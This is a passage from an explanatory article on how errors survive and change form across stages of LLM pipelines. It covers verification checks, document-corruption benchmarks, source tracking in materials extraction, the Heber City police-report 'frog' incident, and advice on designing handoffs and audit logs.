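The second pipeline ran in three ways: without checks, with a check after the last stage, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. As before, a program did the checks by comparing numbers with reference values.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Checks between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
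| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies its output at all. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could not have lowered the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference from no checks is probably variation between runs. The checks between stages identified figures for the next model to replace. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of checking early from the effect of correcting errors at all. A fairer test would let the end check correct the report or send it back to an earlier stage. The program found 67.1% of the errors in the first pipeline's reviewed reports, so such a check might have removed many of them.

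The checks also had the correct figures to compare against, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct number. An event pipeline has the source text but no list of correct values, so a program can't check a phrase like "led to" by matching it. A person or a model has to read the passage to check a causal link or a hedge, and these checks produce many more false alarms.

Even with the right figures, the next stage removed the wrong number without inserting the right one in 87 of the 266 cases, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality rating. The rating measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

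### Why the survival formula misses

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. Each *s* is the share of errors that escapes one check.

> Survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

They measured 16.2%, and attributed the gap to numbers that changed format, for example through rounding. A larger problem is that the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%. If their misses had been independent, as the formula assumes, the three together would have flagged 89.4%. Adding a second check of the same kind therefore helps less than the formula predicts, and a different kind of check may help more.

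The escape rates are misleading because they again count all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The last column below shows the share of errors flagged divided by the share still present. It is approximate because the program that counted surviving errors couldn't match every error whose format had changed.

| Check placed after | Errors still in the text | Flagged, of all planted errors | Flagged, of errors still in the text |
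|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Calculation | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writing | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

In Singh and Pawar's study, the last check flagged about 43% of the errors that reached it. They advise against paying for this check when money is short because it flagged only 10.7% of all errors, but few errors were left by then. Errors seem harder to catch once the figures are in prose, though the share caught falls much less steeply than one would infer from the escape rates.

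The table also shows that flagging an error often doesn't fix it. The first check flagged three-quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of them were still in the next stage's output. Where the right value is known, ordinary code should write it into the record rather than leaving the correction to the next model.

### Long chains of rewriting

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times over. One news item reported a lorry driver's fine after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai:

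| Round | What the English version reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | The driver's fine, after a slab damaged a car "worth up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A $50,000 fine for a bus, after a rock fell from it |
| 50 | $50,000 in compensation for a bus, after a rock hit it |
| 100 | $50,000 in compensation for a small car, after a rock hit it |

The party at fault has become the victim. The number 50,000 appears in every version, but it is first the value of a car, then a fine, and then compensation. A check that only searched for the number would have passed all of them.

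When news articles were translated repeatedly, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower temperature and stricter prompts slowed the loss. The main experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that are now old, and hardly any pipeline has 100 steps. The damage was slight at the second round, which is closer to ordinary use. Repeated paraphrase can also make claims steadily more certain, as it did with the X-ray sentences.

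*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports a harder test of stronger models. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields of work and edits that another edit can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense type, then merges the files in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original. Each run had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and a program written for each field compared the result with the original. The table gives results for the best three of the 19 models.

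| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

On average, these three models damaged about 25% of the content. Roughly 80% of the total damage came from large failures, meaning round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. An average loss per stage would therefore describe few real runs. Multiplying losses across stages is unreliable here too. If GPT 5.4 had lost 5.7% in every round trip, as it did in the first, its final score would have been about 56 instead of 71.5.

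Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly altered it. Counting events before and after a stage would catch deletions but not alterations. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, caused more damage than local edits. This is a concern for pipelines, which reorganise everything they read. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, ending at 91.4 on those of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and at 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

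The 25% figure is probably already too high for the best current models. GPT-4o scored 14.7 on the same test, and GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o that Laban and colleagues used. The models also had a disadvantage that a builder can remove. Each edit started from the latest version of the document, and the model could not consult the original.

### When stages help

Splitting a task into stages can also make the output more accurate. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract data on 396 alloys from 100 articles. They compared a single pass, a four-stage pipeline, and the same pipeline with source tracking, in which every stage records the text that supports each value and passes it on.

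The scores below are for tuples, which are groups of related values, such as the type, size and volume of a particle in the metal. A tuple counts as correct only if every value in it is right. The microstructure scores cover only the alloys that the pipeline identified. In the overall scores, alloys that it missed or invented also count as errors.

| Method | Microstructure precision | Microstructure recall | Overall precision | Overall recall |
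|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.920 | 0.843 |
| Stages | 0.774 | 0.882 | 0.971 | 0.830 |
| Stages with source tracking | 0.888 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.947 |

For microstructure, the hardest category, extracting in stages raised recall but lowered precision somewhat, because the model more often filled in values that the articles didn't report. Adding source tracking raised precision above the single-pass level. Across all categories, by contrast, stages alone raised precision and slightly lowered recall, partly because the staged pipeline missed 43 alloys, compared with 37 for the single pass. With source tracking, the staged pipeline missed 13.

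One article contrasted "the FSP condition" with "the FSA specimen". Without the surrounding text, the pipeline could not identify which alloy the second phrase referred to, and it lost the first alloy. "The site" in the pier passage could cause the same problem, because the site can't be identified from a record separated from the sentences about the crane.

Source tracking did not prevent every unsupported inference. One article gave a base strength of 165 megapascals and a contribution of 244.3 from small particles. The model added them and recorded the sum, 409, as a measured strength, although nobody had measured it. On mechanical properties, source tracking raised recall from 0.896 in the single pass to 0.991, but precision fell from 0.978 to 0.941. In most of the remaining errors in that category, the model attached a value to the wrong alloy.

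The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. The experts compared their own labels with a model's output before settling the final answers, which may have favoured the pipeline. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear how much of each article the later stages received without source tracking, so the benefit of the quotations can't be separated from the benefit of seeing the article. Extra stages don't always help, as Asgari and colleagues found in their study of clinical notes.

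### Film dialogue in a police report

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The software first transcribes the audio. According to the Denver newspaper Westword (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a draft from the transcript, and the officer edits the draft and pastes it into the department's system.

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing the product when it produced a draft stating that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer* that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats his account. The city's police chief, however, said in The Park Record's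 *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) that he had heard the story from a relative in another Utah police department, and that the film was *Harry Potter*. In both versions, dialogue from a film entered the draft as an event.

The transcript may well have been accurate. But a transcript of the words alone doesn't show that they came from a television. A model that receives only the words can't recover that fact, though the officer can, having been in the room. The frog made this error easy to notice. If the film had been a crime drama and a character had shouted that someone had a gun, the draft might have read like an ordinary report.

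Axon generally relies on human review to catch such errors. Its *Draft One User Guide* makes users responsible for reviewing and verifying the text before they act on it. The draft also contains prompts for missing details, which the officer must fill in or delete before continuing. A spokesperson told Westword that Axon had also calibrated the model to remove creativity and embellishment.

An optional setting inserts obvious errors to make sure officers read the draft. The sheriff's office in nearby Summit County used it in a trial and then declined to buy the product because finding and correcting the errors took up much of the time saved. Heber City had the setting turned off, and its police chief told The Park Record he hadn't known about it. By May 2026 his department was routinely using AI-written reports. He said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*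 (2026) that they took about 10 minutes instead of an hour and were better than what officers had written before, but this is his impression rather than a measured error rate.

Measuring an error rate afterwards would be difficult. In July 2025 EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor the edited versions, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If a finished report contains a false statement, there is no saved draft to check whether the software or the officer wrote it. Axon points to an audit log, which records who used the tool, when, and with which recording, but not what the model wrote. Axon (2025) also describes an analysis that compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the edits. The company could use it to see how often officers correct the software, but a defence lawyer would need the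 wording of a particular draft.

### Designing the handoffs

A pipeline should give every stage the whole source text if the document is short, or at least the sentences each record came from and their neighbours if it is long. This takes more compute because the model reads the same text several times. Rereading the source can also reintroduce the order-of-mention errors that Yamin and colleagues found, so a later stage whose output conflicts with a record should flag the conflict instead of silently changing the record.

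Each event, actor and link needs an identifier that stays the same from stage to stage, along with the words that support it. For the pier passage, part of the handoff could look like this:

> Event 2: collapse. What collapsed: a crane ("a crane operated by Ostrow Freight collapsed"). Place: not stated.
>
> Event 4: corrosion ("corrosion").
>
> Link 1: event 4 to event 2. Certainty: possible ("may have contributed to"). According to: the regulator.

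The paraphrase stage can then attach "link 1" to the sentence it writes. Code removes the label before publication, but an auditor can use it to trace the sentence back to the quotation.

Checks belong before each step that makes errors harder to recognise. Each check should compare the output with the source passage, not with the previous stage's output.

| When | Question for the checker | Error it could catch in the faulty output |
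|---|---|---|
| After extraction | Do the quoted words support this slot? | The crane's location |
| After linking | Does the passage present this event as a cause of that one? | The closure causing the collapse, and the delay causing the refusal |
| After paraphrase | Does the text keep the required actors, links and hedges? | The missing port authority, and corrosion stated as fact |

The final text still needs checking, because paraphrasing can add errors to correct records. Earlier stages are worth checking even when the final text looks right. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) found that a capable model could answer correctly from its own knowledge after an earlier stage had failed to retrieve the evidence, so checking only the answer would have missed the retrieval failure.

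More checks also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of sound claims, together they will flag about 27% of them at least once. A flag should therefore send the record back for another attempt or to a reviewer. If a builder can add only one check besides the final one, extraction is a sensible place for it, since every later stage uses the extracted records.

Finally, the pipeline should save each stage's input, output, prompt and model version. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) used saved answers from a three-stage pipeline to count how often a stage corrected an earlier mistake and how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and to trace each final error to the stage where it began. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, so each stage's answer was either right or wrong.

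Errors are harder to trace in an event pipeline because they change form between stages. The false link from the closure to the collapse first appears at the linking stage, so a rule that attributes an error to the first stage where it is visible would point to that stage. If the extractor's output was saved, the auditor can change the crane's place to "not stated" and rerun the linking stage several times. If the link usually disappears, the wrong place caused it, and the extractor needs fixing. If the link keeps appearing, the linking stage produces it even without the wrong place.
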